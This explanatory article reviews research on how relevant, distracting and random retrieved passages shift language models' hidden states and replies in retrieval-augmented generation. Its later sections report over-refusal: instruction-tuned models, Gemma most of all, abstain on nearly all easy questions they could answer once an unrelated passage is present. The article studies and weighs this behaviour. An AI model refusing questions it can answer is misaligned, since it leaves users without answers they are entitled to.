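# How relevant, distracting and random retrieved passages shift a language model's hidden states

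## Retrieval, hidden states and three kinds of passage

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses a search system to help a language model answer questions. The search system fetches passages from a store of documents, and the model generates an answer from a prompt containing the question and those passages. Chat assistants that search the web are a familiar example, and *RAG Collapse* (2026) extends the term to any use of web search, including systems in which the model chooses when to search and which results to open. RAG helps because a model's training stops at some date and covers obscure subjects thinly. A retrieved passage can supply a missing fact without retraining, and it gives the reader a document to check.

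Some of the passages a search returns contain the answer, some are on the right subject but lack the answer, and some are unrelated to the question. They all go into the prompt and change the internal vectors the model computes as it works toward an answer. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026), of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, set out to measure these changes. They gave three language models the same questions with and without passages of different kinds and compared the vectors.

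### How a passage gets into the prompt

A typical retriever turns each stored passage and the question into vectors (embeddings), then returns the k passages whose vectors are nearest to the question's. In *Finding the Right Balance*, Brouillette, Kagabo and Faghihi (2026) describe this as the simplest form of retrieval. Yeh and Li searched MassiveDS, an open collection of about 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) split into 256-word passages, and kept the top 20 passages for each question.

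A passage whose embedding is close to the question's is usually on the same subject, but it may not help answer the question. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth and a sentence that contains the same surname and a birth date, but the date is his son Robert's.

A template then joins an instruction, the passages and the question into one prompt. In Yeh and Li's notation, the answer is a sample from p(Y | I, q, S), where I is the instruction, q the question and S the set of passages. Their main comparison keeps I and q fixed and varies S, with the empty set as the baseline.

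### What happens inside the model

A prompt might contain an instruction, one passage and a question. Yeh and Li use the example of who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967 (Jimi Hendrix). The model first splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector for each, typically a few thousand numbers long. At this point the vector for "fire" is the same whatever text surrounds it.

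The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first is a set of attention heads. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with key vectors from that position and all earlier ones. The comparisons yield weights that add up to one, which the head uses to average value vectors from the same positions. The result goes into the position the query came from. Information moves between tokens only through attention, and only from earlier positions to later ones. If the passage comes before the question, the question's positions can therefore take in information from the passage, but not the reverse.

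The second part is a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Interpretability researchers commonly treat these networks as a store of associations, in which a pattern in the incoming vector triggers the addition of a learned vector. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found some direct support for this in *The Intrusion Pathway*. The feed-forward output at the position of a question's subject favoured that subject's own attributes over those of another subject. The same happened at the words of an unrelated sentence placed before the question, so the network adds associations to a passage's words whether or not they bear on the question. "Store of associations" is still a simplification, because when Kukreja and colleagues deleted the complete feed-forward output at the subject, they could not attribute all of the damage to the missing associations.

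Both parts add their output to what is already there. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update for one position in a form equivalent to

h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + u_l

where h_l is the hidden state after layer l (the vector the model holds for that position), a_l is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, and u_l is the output of its feed-forward network. The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Written out over all L layers it is

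h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + u_1) + (a_2 + u_2) + … + (a_L + u_L)

so no layer erases what an earlier one wrote. It can only add a vector that cancels it.

When a model processes a question twice, once with a retrieved passage and once alone, the last token of the prompt and its starting vector h_0 are the same in both runs. By the sum, any difference between that token's two final states consists of differences in the a's and u's. The passage's effect on that position, however large it becomes, must first enter through attention heads, because a feed-forward network returns the same output when given the same input.

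### Why the last prompt token

To produce a word, the model takes the final hidden state at the last position, normalizes it, and multiplies it by one vector for each token in the vocabulary. These are the unembedding vectors. Each product is a score, or logit, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

logit(t) = w_t · norm(h_L)

P(t) = exp(logit(t)) / Σ exp(logit(s)), summed over all tokens s

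Yeh and Li chose the last position of the prompt because the model predicts the first token of the answer directly from the hidden state there. Every prompt also has a last position, however long the passage is, so its vector can be compared across conditions. It is the only position that can attend to every token of the prompt.

*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) replaced the residual stream in a small model, SmolLM2-135M, for a question about the language of France with the one for a question about the capital of Australia. The model answered "Canberra" no matter which of its 30 layers received the replacement. This result is almost guaranteed, because later layers have no other input. Kukreja and colleagues ran a more informative test that replaced only the state at the last position. They gave models prompts with unrelated text in front, then swapped in the last-token state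 from a run without that text. This recovered an average of 97.6% of the lost accuracy across four tasks.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that this choice has limits. One vector at one position doesn't capture how the model processes the passage token by token, or what happens after the first word of the answer, when the model works at new positions that each attend to the passage separately.

### Relevant, distracting and random passages

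Yeh and Li sort passages by their relation to a question. A relevant passage contains the correct answer or partial information that directly supports it. A distracting passage is close to the question in meaning but does not support the answer, and may mislead. A random passage is far from the question in meaning and does not help.

For the Monterey question, the relevant passage is an excerpt on guitar showmanship. A musician recalls smashing his instrument on stage, and the text then describes how Hendrix sometimes burned his own, most famously at Monterey, apparently to outdo the destruction by Pete Townshend and Keith Moon of The Who. The distracting passage reads like notes for a music programme. It previews a showdown at Monterey in 1967 and includes calls to turn things up, smash them and burn them, but it doesn't mention Hendrix. The random passage is a list of remarks about film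 casting, including Warren Beatty in *Splendour in the Grass* and Richard Beymer in *West Side Story*.

The researchers had GPT-5 label each of the 20 retrieved passages as relevant, distracting or neutral, and excluded the neutral ones. Their instructions defined "distracting" broadly, to include passages that contradict the correct answer, passages with plausible but misleading facts, and passages that merely discuss something connected with the question without offering a hint. In a manual check of a sample of 50, all the "relevant" labels were correct, and under 5% of the distracting passages gave indirect help towards the answer.

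For the random class, they used passages retrieved for another question in the same dataset. These passages are therefore fluent prose, often about the same sort of trivia, rather than scrambled words.

### The same passages under other names

Other researchers use these terms differently. Amiraz and colleagues call every passage that does not help "irrelevant", whether it is distracting or random, and credit the distinction between the two to *The Power of Noise* by Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024). In studies of individual attention heads, "irrelevant" usually means a coherent statement from an unrelated domain, which Yeh and Li call random. Those studies use "random" for a single word or a short meaningless string.

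In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) object to calling every passage that lacks the answer "irrelevant". For example, a question about which continent Greece is on could follow a statement that Messi plays football, that Japan is in Asia, or that Greece is in Asia. All three statements count as irrelevant in the usual retrieval sense because none contains the answer, but nobody would expect them to affect a model in the same way. In *LFD*, a study of how different layers use retrieved text, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) also use "irrelevant", or simply "noise", for random Wikipedia documents.

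| Work | Term | Example or source | Nearest class in Yeh and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amiraz and colleagues | irrelevant | any passage without the answer | distracting or random |
| Niu and colleagues | related | the colour of a banana's flesh, before a question about mangoes | distracting |
| Niu and colleagues | irrelevant | the capital of Canada, before the same question | random |
| Niu and colleagues | random | the single word "Promotion" | none |
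| Kukreja and colleagues | golden | a sentence naming Berlin as Germany's capital | relevant |
| Kukreja and colleagues | counterfactual | a sentence naming Munich instead | distracting |
| Kukreja and colleagues | irrelevant | a remark that computers are useful | random |
| Sun and colleagues | irrelevant, noise | random Wikipedia documents | random |

The match is loosest for "related" contexts. A sentence giving the capital of France looks like a distractor when the question is about Germany, but in Kukreja and colleagues' worked example it raised the logit of "Berlin", probably because it showed the model what kind of answer to give. These contexts are also only about a sentence long, whereas Yeh and Li's are 256 words, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

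### What the model can answer without help

Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from its weights alone, the learned numbers that stay fixed while it runs. To test for it, Yeh and Li give the model each question without a passage and have another language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, judge the reply. They label the question easy for the tested model if the reply is correct and hard otherwise.

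Each label applies to one model and one question, and labels can differ considerably between models. Each dataset contributed 200 questions. Of the 200 from PopQA, a set about lesser-known people and things, 66 were easy for Gemma3-27B, 93 for Llama4-17B and 152 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Qwen's count is much higher, and Qwen judged its own answers, although a manual check of 50 judgments found only one error. StrategyQA questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that guesses will get about half of them right, and some questions must have been labelled "easy" because the model guessed correctly.

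Models also differ in how they were trained. A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model, the kind most people use, is a base model trained further to follow requests. The difference matters for RAG because a model can also abstain, for instance by saying that the passage lacks the information. Comparing the two versions helps show whether an effect was present after the first stage of training or appeared with the second. Yeh and Li could make this comparison for Gemma and Llama but not for Qwen, whose developers had not released the base version.

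### Why look inside at all

Most earlier work on RAG took the simpler approach of counting right and wrong answers. Suppose a model names Hendrix without a passage and gives a different reply with one. The model may have taken the passage as evidence, or the passage may have suppressed an answer the weights would otherwise have supplied. If the reply is a refusal, the model may have had the answer available and declined anyway. Yeh and Li argue that outputs alone cannot tell these cases apart. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, since "Jimi Hendrix" after the relevant passage could come from the passage or from memory. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes the general point that two models with identical behaviour can run quite different computations.

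Accuracy results have also generalized poorly across setups. Cuconasu and colleagues reported that adding random documents to the prompt could raise accuracy by as much as 35%. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) re-examined the effect and found that it disappeared for several newer instruction-tuned models and was much smaller for Llama 3. The accuracy scores in both studies don't measure how the random text affected the model internally.

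Hidden states offer a more direct view, though they also need interpreting. Yeh and Li find that random passages often move the hidden state furthest from where the question alone would leave it. This differs from the expectation they begin with, which most people would share. A relevant passage should move the state most because it adds new information, especially on hard questions, where the model has little knowledge of its own. A random passage, which adds nothing useful, should leave the state roughly unchanged.

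## How a shift in hidden states is measured

Yeh and Li's finding about random passages depends on how they sorted questions and passages, and on how they measured the distance between hidden states, which are vectors of thousands of numbers. Each of their three measures discards some of the information in a hidden state, so two passages can have similar effects by one measure and quite different effects by another.

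### Questions, models and labels

Yeh and Li drew 200 questions at random from each of four datasets. TriviaQA's questions come from trivia and quiz websites. Natural Questions (NQ) consists of searches that people typed into Google, with answers that annotators found on Wikipedia. PopQA contains simple factual questions based on entries in the Wikidata database. StrategyQA's questions require several unstated steps. For instance, to work out whether Aristotle used a laptop, a model has to compare the dates of his life with the date of the laptop's invention.

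The three models were Google's Gemma3-27B, Meta's Llama4-17B and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. The passage search used Contriever as its embedding model, and a reranking step helped select the top 20 passages. The table gives the number of hard questions for each model, out of the 200 in each dataset.

| Dataset | Hard for Gemma | Hard for Llama | Hard for Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 50 | 42 | 41 |
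| NQ | 83 | 82 | 79 |
| PopQA | 134 | 107 | 48 |
| StrategyQA | 45 | 60 | 60 |

Each model has its own group of hard questions, and some of these groups are small. On PopQA, Gemma has 134 hard questions and Qwen has 48, so any difference in how the two models behave on hard questions may come from the questions themselves.

GPT-5 labeled each passage using the question and its acceptable answers. It had to quote the supporting text and classify the support as direct, indirect or one step in a longer chain of reasoning. A passage that supplied only an intermediate fact still counted as relevant. This matters most for StrategyQA, where few passages will contain the "yes" or "no" itself. If the question were whether Aristotle used a laptop, a passage with his dates would qualify, but the model answering the question would still have to supply the date laptops appeared. In TriviaQA, a relevant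 passage can contain the answer itself.

Qwen classified each reply as correct, incorrect or an abstention. A manual check of 50 classifications found only one error, which is reassuring, but with such a small sample the true error rate could be as high as about 10%.

In the main comparison, each prompt contained either a single passage (relevant, distracting or random) or no passage. Yeh and Li evidently collected several replies per question in each passage condition, presumably with different passages. With random passages, Gemma answered hard PopQA questions correctly 0.1% of the time, but if there had been only one reply to each of the 134 questions, a single correct reply would have made the rate 0.7%. Replies to the same question aren't independent, so the number of questions is a better guide to the sample size than the number of replies.

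### Plotting the states in two dimensions

The first measure is a plot of the final-layer hidden state at the last prompt token, which Yeh and Li made using principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the average of all the states and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first. A state's positions along these two directions are its coordinates on the plot.

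A plot of this kind can make two states look closer than they are, but not farther apart, because it shows only the first two directions. Suppose two states differ by 3 along the first direction, 4 along the second and 12 along a third. They are 13 apart in three dimensions, since √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13, but only 5 apart on the plot. So if the states for random passages appear far from the no-passage states, they are far from them. States for relevant passages that appear close to the no-passage states may still differ from them along directions that the plot leaves out.

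The axes also depend on which states go into the analysis. If random passages cause most of the variation, the first axis will point roughly towards the random group, and a smaller difference between relevant and no-passage states may barely be visible. Analysing another model or layer separately produces new axes, so gaps of the same width on two plots may represent differences of different sizes.

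### Cosine similarity

For a number that uses every dimension, Yeh and Li computed the cosine similarity between the state with a passage and the state for the question alone:

cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

Here h is the hidden state for the question alone, h′ is the hidden state with the passage, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The similarity is 1 if h and h′ point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Yeh and Li then compared the similarities for prompts that led to correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions.

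The cosine formula divides by both lengths, so a change of length alone leaves the cosine at 1. The cosine also doesn't show which way a state has turned. Two passages could both give a cosine of 0.8 even if one turns the state towards the correct answer and the other towards a refusal.

A component shared by all the states can also make cosine similarities hard to interpret. Suppose every state is the sum of the same vector of length 10 and a prompt-dependent vector of length 2 at right angles to it. Two such states have a cosine of 0.96 if their prompt-dependent parts are at right angles, and 0.92 if they point in opposite directions. Both values are close to 1, even though the prompt-dependent part has changed completely. PCA subtracts the average state, which removes the shared component, so it can show a wide gap between states whose cosine is close to 1.

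### Linear probes and distance from the boundary

The third measure tests whether a linear probe, a simple classifier, can tell two groups of states apart. The probe learns a weight vector w and a number b, and assigns a state x to one group if w · x + b is positive and to the other if it is negative. The states where w · x + b equals zero form a flat boundary between the groups.

Before training the probe, Yeh and Li used PCA to reduce each state to 16 numbers and scaled the result to length 1. They trained on 80% of the data, tested on the other 20%, and repeated the training with ten random seeds. Alongside accuracy they reported the average distance of the test states from the boundary:

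d = (1/N) Σ |w · x_i + b| / ‖w‖

where N is the number of test states. The absolute value means that a state on the wrong side of the boundary adds to the average just as one on the right side does, so d only makes sense together with the accuracy.

Accuracy alone reveals little about the size of a shift, because a flat boundary can separate two tight clusters perfectly whether the gap between them is wide or narrow. In Yeh and Li's tests, the probe told no-passage states from random-passage states almost perfectly, and it also told no-passage states from relevant-passage states with high accuracy. Judged by accuracy, then, the two kinds of passage look much alike. The distances differ clearly:

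| Model | Random, TriviaQA | Relevant, TriviaQA | Random, StrategyQA | Relevant, StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Llama4-17B | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

The distance is larger for random passages in every row, but there is no general threshold for a large shift. On StrategyQA, Llama's distance for relevant passages is the same as Qwen's for random ones, so comparing distances is only informative within a model.

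The distance also depends on how widely the states are scattered, because Yeh and Li scaled them all to length 1. For example, two equally large groups might have centres one unit either side of a boundary through the origin, with the states in each group also varying in directions parallel to the boundary. If that variation has a size of 0.8, scaling a state to length 1 leaves it 1/√(1² + 0.8²) = 0.78 from the boundary. If the variation has a size of 3.1, the distance is 0.31. These are Gemma's two TriviaQA values, yet the centres are equally far apart before scaling in both cases.

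Differences in scatter could explain some of Gemma's result, but probably not all of it, since both comparisons include the same no-passage states. If nearly all the random passages lead to similar refusals, their final states may lie close together, which would increase d even without a larger shift.

Yeh and Li don't report how many states were in each class, which makes the accuracies harder to interpret. With 20 random passages per question and one no-passage prompt, a probe that always predicted "random" would be right 95% of the time. They also don't say whether all the prompts for one question went to the same side of the 80/20 split. If those prompts were divided between the two sides, the probe was partly tested on questions it was trained on.

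The probe can have low accuracy even when two groups differ, because the reduction to 16 dimensions keeps only the directions with the most variation, and the difference could lie in a direction it discards. If the probe succeeds, the model still may not use the difference the probe finds.

### Splitting a shift into length and direction

Neither the cosine nor the probe takes account of a state's original length. This would be a serious gap if the length of the final state affected the answer, but for most current models it has almost no effect. As the previous section explained, the model normalizes the final state before computing logits. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Simulated Adoption*, worked through the consequences for RMSNorm, a common form of normalization that divides a vector by a multiple of its length. It also applies some learned weights, which can be folded into the unembedding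 vectors. Apart from a constant, the logit of token t is then

logit(t) = w_t · h / ‖h‖

Multiplying h by 2 also doubles ‖h‖, and every logit stays the same.

Write the state with a passage as h′ = h + Δ, where Δ is the shift. Any shift is the sum of a part along h, which makes the state longer or shorter, and a part at right angles to h, which turns it. If Δ_⊥ is the part at right angles and the shift is small, Zhang and Lin's formula for the change in a logit reduces to

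change in logit(t) ≈ (w_t · Δ_⊥) / ‖h‖

The part along h has dropped out. A passage can change the first word of the answer only by turning the final state.

For larger shifts it is easier to calculate the new state directly. By Pythagoras, adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to a state of length 10 gives a new state of length √(10² + 5²) = 11.18. Its component in the original direction is still 10, but normalization reduces this to 10/11.18 = 0.894, down from 1. This is also the cosine between the new state and the original, and it corresponds to a turn of about 27 degrees.

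The next table compares this shift with two others of the same size. The last column is for a token whose unembedding vector has length 20 and points along the original state, so its logit starts at 20.

| Shift of length 5 | New length | Cosine with the original | Logit of the aligned token |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same direction as the state | 15 | 1 | 20 |
| In the opposite direction | 5 | 1 | 20 |
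| At right angles | 11.18 | 0.894 | 17.9 |

All three shifts move the state by 5 units, so they are equal when measured by distance alone, but only the last affects the logits.

The drop from 20 to 17.9 wouldn't necessarily change the answer. Suppose the added vector points along the unembedding vector of a competing token, also of length 20. That token's logit rises from 0 to 8.9, still well below 17.9, and would overtake only if the added vector were longer than 10. If the added vector were instead orthogonal to every token's unembedding vector, the cosine would still be 0.894, but all the logits would shrink by the same proportion and keep their order. The cosine therefore measures how far the state has turned, but the unembedding vectors are needed to work out how the turn affects the logits.

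The length of a hidden state does matter before the final layer, because each later layer adds its output to the residual stream, and a given addition turns a longer state less. Adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to a state of length 20 gives a cosine of 0.970 between the states before and after the addition, compared with 0.894 for a state of length 10. A passage that lengthened the state halfway through the model could therefore weaken the effect of later additions.

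Zhang and Lin measured both parts of the shift in three smaller models, using 300 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU and MMLU-Pro benchmarks. They placed false claims before the questions and kept only the cases where a model switched from the correct answer to the false one. On average, the false claim changed the state's length by only a few percent, making it slightly longer in Llama-3.1-8B and slightly shorter in Qwen-3-4B and GLM-4-9B. The average ratio of the state's length without the claim to its length with the claim was 0.978 in Llama-3.1-8B, about 1.01 in Qwen-3-4B and 1.06 in GLM-4-9B.

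They also compared the shift with the unembedding vector of the correct answer. The average cosines were −0.115 for Qwen, −0.060 for Llama and −0.146 for GLM. Zhang and Lin conclude that the false claim moves the state roughly at right angles to this vector, bypassing the correct answer without directly suppressing it. But cosines near zero are unsurprising, because two unrelated vectors with thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles. The averages are also all negative, and a long enough shift with a slightly negative cosine can reduce the correct answer's logit considerably, so these results don't rule out direct suppression.

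Zhang and Lin report that this cosine accounts for 90% of the variation in the size of the logit drop in Qwen and 87% in GLM. Much of that relationship follows from the definitions, because the logit is a product of the state and the unembedding vector. The measurements still give good reason to focus on direction, at least for this kind of conflict. It is less certain that the same holds for Yeh and Li's models, because Zhang and Lin tested no model above 9 billion parameters and no mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks. Yeh and Li's Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B are both mixture-of-experts models.

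### The first word of the reply

All three measures use the final hidden state, which determines the first token of a reply, so they are sensitive to how the reply begins. A model might reply "Jimi Hendrix" without a passage and "According to the passage, Jimi Hendrix" with one. The final state has to favour "Jimi" in the first case and "According" in the second, which could produce a large shift even though the answer is unchanged. An answer and a refusal may also both start with "The", in which case their final states could be quite similar and the difference would appear only in later tokens.

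The link between shifts in hidden states and the model's replies is a correlation. Yeh and Li chose which passage went into each prompt, so their experiment can show that changing the passage changes both the state and the reply, but not which part of the change in the state matters for the reply. Testing that requires intervening on the state itself, for example with activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run of the model into another.

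### The prompt without a passage

The study measures every shift as a distance from the hidden state for the question alone, but adding a passage changes more than the information in the prompt. It makes the prompt about 256 words longer, so the last token is at a much later position and the model's attention heads average over many more earlier tokens. The presence of a document may also affect how the model phrases its reply, whatever the document contains.

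The wording around the passage may differ too. Yeh and Li print the prompts they gave to GPT-5 and to the Qwen judge, but not the one the three models answered. If that prompt included an instruction to answer from the documents, the instruction would mean little when there were no documents, and it could encourage a refusal when the document was about something unrelated to the question, such as film casting. Some of the shift would then come from the combination of instruction and passage, and a different instruction might reduce it.

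Random passages move the final state further than relevant ones, and extra length alone can't explain this because both kinds are 256-word chunks from the same collection. This comparison is more reliable than any single distance from the no-passage state. The distance for relevant passages is harder to interpret because it combines the effect of the evidence with the effect of having any passage at all, and the two could partly cancel. Another baseline, such as the same instruction with a passage-length piece of neutral filler, would help separate them. Random passages are only a partial substitute for this baseline because instruction-tuned models often respond to them by refusing to answer.

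## Why random passages cause large shifts and refusals

Random passages also tend to move the final state furthest on NQ, as they do on TriviaQA and StrategyQA. In the instruction-tuned models Yeh and Li tested, the average probe distances on NQ were 0.77 for random passages and 0.37 for relevant ones in Gemma, 0.70 and 0.40 in Llama, and 0.61 and 0.28 in Qwen.

Yeh and Li grouped replies by the hidden state's cosine similarity to the question-only state and found that abstentions were much more common when similarity was low. Gemma answered all of the easy TriviaQA questions correctly without a passage. With a random passage in the prompt, it abstained on 97.6% of them and answered only 1.7% correctly.

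The table gives the results for easy questions with one random passage, in percent. Wrong answers make up the remainder.

| Model and dataset | Base, correct | Base, abstained | Tuned, correct | Tuned, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 89.4 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 97.6 |
| Gemma, NQ | 66.5 | 21.3 | 2.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemma, PopQA | 71.5 | 4.3 | 0.2 | 94.7 |
| Gemma, StrategyQA | 65.6 | 13.5 | 1.2 | 98.3 |
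| Llama, TriviaQA | 91.0 | 1.0 | 38.7 | 58.8 |
| Llama, NQ | 76.4 | 4.1 | 34.5 | 60.2 |
| Llama, PopQA | 74.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 98.8 |
| Llama, StrategyQA | 74.1 | 1.0 | 13.8 | 80.1 |

Llama refused less often than Gemma on three of the four datasets. When it answered an easy TriviaQA question, it was right about 94% of the time, so the random passage seems to have mostly changed whether Llama answered rather than damaged its ability to answer correctly. However, the questions it still answered may be the ones it was most likely to get right anyway.

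Qwen's results also suggest that larger shifts go with lower accuracy. Its probe distance for random passages was smallest on StrategyQA, followed by TriviaQA, NQ and PopQA, where it reached 0.66. Its accuracy on easy questions fell in the same order, from 46.4% to 33.9%, 22.3% and 0.5%. But four datasets are too few to establish a trend, and Llama's results don't follow the same order.

### What instruction tuning changes

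The base models mostly kept answering when given random passages. Yeh and Li report that the large shift from these passages also nearly disappears in the base versions of Gemma and Llama. They conclude that instruction tuning amplifies a weak "refusal mode" already present in the base models, and that the tuned models enter this mode when they detect that a passage is useless.

Tuned models abstain much more often than base models when given a random passage, even though the exact rates vary. Yeh and Li put abstention at under 20% for base models and over 60% for tuned ones, which is true of Gemma on TriviaQA but not of every case. Base Gemma abstained on 35.8% of hard NQ questions, and tuned Llama abstained on just under 60% of easy TriviaQA questions.

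The evidence about the hidden states is weaker. For the base models, Yeh and Li show only PCA plots, without the cosine similarities or final-layer probe distances they give for the tuned models. Base Gemma abstained often on NQ, yet its plot shows no separate group for random passages. The two-dimensional plot may hide a difference, or the abstentions may have begun in too many different ways to form a group.

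### Benefits and costs of refusing

Refusing prevents many wrong answers. On hard TriviaQA questions with a random passage, base Gemma answered 65.4% incorrectly and tuned Gemma 1.9%. But tuned Gemma also refused nearly all the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. Whether refusing is better overall depends on the mix of questions and on how much harm a wrong answer does.

A rough calculation shows how much the mix of easy and hard questions matters. Three-quarters of TriviaQA questions are easy for Gemma. If the same split applies to the base model, base Gemma would give about 71 correct and 21 wrong answers per 100 questions, and tuned Gemma would give about one correct and one wrong. Tuning would then prevent 20 wrong answers but lose 70 correct ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about three and a half times as much harm as a correct one does good. On PopQA,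 where two-thirds of the questions are hard for Gemma, tuning would prevent about 59 wrong answers and lose 30 correct ones, so the refusals would be worthwhile even if a wrong answer did only slightly more than half as much harm as a correct one does good.

A model would do better on both datasets if it refused only the questions it couldn't answer without retrieval. Gemma abstained on 97.6% of easy TriviaQA questions and 98.1% of hard ones, so its refusals barely depended on difficulty. Llama was somewhat more selective, at 58.8% and 79.2%. Yeh and Li argue that an ideal model would point out the missing evidence and still answer from what it learned in training. That seems right for a general assistant, but a company that wants answers drawn only from its own documents might prefer the refusal.

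### Refusals in other retrieval studies

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, also found that models refuse questions they can answer, as Yeh and Li's did. They sampled 16 replies per question to estimate what each model knew. Without passages, Qwen-2.5-7B never refused a question it should have answered. With ten unhelpful passages, it refused 35.5% of the questions it should have answered, and only about half of its refusals were appropriate. Zhou and colleagues call these passages irrelevant, but they chose them for similarity to the question, so most would be distracting in Yeh and Li's terms.

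Zhou and colleagues also changed the refusal rate by training the model further. Training it to reply "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong raised wrongful refusals with ten unhelpful passages to 67.8%. Training it instead on prompts that included unhelpful passages, with the correct answer as the target wherever the model knew it, lowered the rate to 27.0%. This supports the view that training largely determines how a model reacts to unhelpful passages.

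Llama-2-13B, an older model, reacted differently. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) gave it a few worked examples, then questions with passages retrieved for other questions, much like Yeh and Li's random class. Accuracy fell sharply on all five datasets. The errors they describe for unhelpful passages include answers copied from the passage and invented ones, so a random passage can reduce accuracy without causing a refusal. After fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples with a mixture of helpful and unhelpful passages, the model did about as well with random passages as a model fine-tuned and tested without retrieval.

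In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that retrieval can reduce refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o changed little, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may make a model more confident. Yeh and Li's results with random passages are evidence against this as a general explanation.

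Different starting points explain part of the disagreement. Gemini's abstention rate couldn't rise above 100%, while the rate for Yeh and Li's easy questions starts at zero and can only rise. The passages also differ. Joren and colleagues used sources that were supplied with each dataset or retrieved for the question, and these often contained the answer or something close to it. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar contrast for unanswerable questions. Models abstained almost perfectly when every retrieved document indicated that there was no answer, but much less reliably when most of the documents seemed to support an answer. The study also found that models abstained accurately when retrieval was consistently poor. A single random passage resembles that case because nothing in the prompt points to an answer.

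Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if a plausible answer, correct or not, can be constructed from it. A passage claiming that Pete Townshend burned his guitar at Monterey would therefore be sufficient, although Yeh and Li would call it distracting. A passage that supplies only one of two necessary facts would be relevant for Yeh and Li but insufficient for Joren and colleagues. Random passages are almost always insufficient.

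Insufficient context alone is a poor reason to refuse. The stronger models in Joren and colleagues' tests still answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some correct answers came from what the model had learned in training, some from guessing between two options, and some from combining a fact in the context with learned knowledge. Joren and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to predict wrong answers from whether the context was sufficient and how confident the model was. Among the questions the models answered, using the classifier to decide when to abstain raised the share of correct answers by 2–10%. A similar rule could recover many of the easy questions that Gemma refuses, provided Gemma's confidence still helps predict whether its answers are correct when the prompt contains a random passage.

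### The first word as a simpler explanation

The large shift in the final state may have a simpler cause than a refusal mode. As the previous section explained, this state is sensitive to how the reply begins, and a refusal usually starts with a different word from an answer. For the Monterey question, a refusal might start with "The", as in "The document does not say", instead of "Jimi". That difference alone could produce the large shift, whatever led the model to refuse. This is an inference from how the model computes its output, and Yeh and Li don't test it.

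The logit formula from the previous section puts a minimum on the size of the turn. Let A be the first token of the answer and R the first token of the refusal. If u is the final state scaled to length 1, the lead of A over R is (w_A − w_R) · u. Suppose a passage turns u into u′ and reduces this lead by D. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

D = (w_A − w_R) · (u − u′) ≤ ‖w_A − w_R‖ ‖u − u′‖

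For vectors of length 1, ‖u − u′‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, u′), which gives

cos(h, h′) ≤ 1 − D² / (2 ‖w_A − w_R‖²)

A confident change of first word requires a larger turn in the hidden state than a marginal one. Suppose both unembedding vectors have length 20 and are at right angles, so that ‖w_A − w_R‖² = 800. If "Jimi" leads "The" by 10 without the passage and trails it by 10 with the passage, D is 20 and the cosine can be at most 0.75, a turn of at least 41 degrees. If the lead only changes from 1 to −1, the cosine can be as high as 0.9975, a turn of about 4 degrees.

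The same bound applies when a passage changes one answer into another. But refusals tend to open the same way whatever the question. If Gemma begins most refusals with the same few words, the final states for those refusals must turn towards the same few unembedding vectors. They would then form a separate group on a PCA plot and lie far from the probe's boundary. The states for changed answers would turn towards a different name for each question, so they would be less likely to form a group.

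This would also explain the small shifts in base models. They usually give an answer despite the random passage, and if it starts with the same word as before, the final state should change little. But the refusal-mode explanation also predicts small shifts, since base models rarely refuse. Both explanations also imply the correlation between cosine similarity and abstention, so that correlation doesn't help decide between them.

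The first-word explanation accounts only for the size of the final-layer shift, not for the refusal itself, and that size may reveal little about how the model arrived at the refusal. Some earlier computation must respond to the mismatch between the passage and the question. The section on attention heads describes how unrelated text enters that computation.

### Signs of refusal before the final layer

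Other studies have found signs of refusal in the middle layers, where the hidden state is less closely tied to the next word. Researchers usually average the hidden states separately for prompts that call for a refusal and prompts that call for an answer, then subtract one average from the other to get a refusal direction. They then add this direction to the model's hidden states, or remove it, and check whether the replies change.

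Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used this method on questions whose passages lacked the answer. They tested Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on four datasets. Adding a large enough multiple of the direction made the models abstain in 96% of cases, and removing it made them more likely to answer even when the passage was insufficient. The best directions came from layers near the middle. They also worked fairly well on other datasets, where the share of unanswerable questions they detected fell by an average of 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for a trained classifier.

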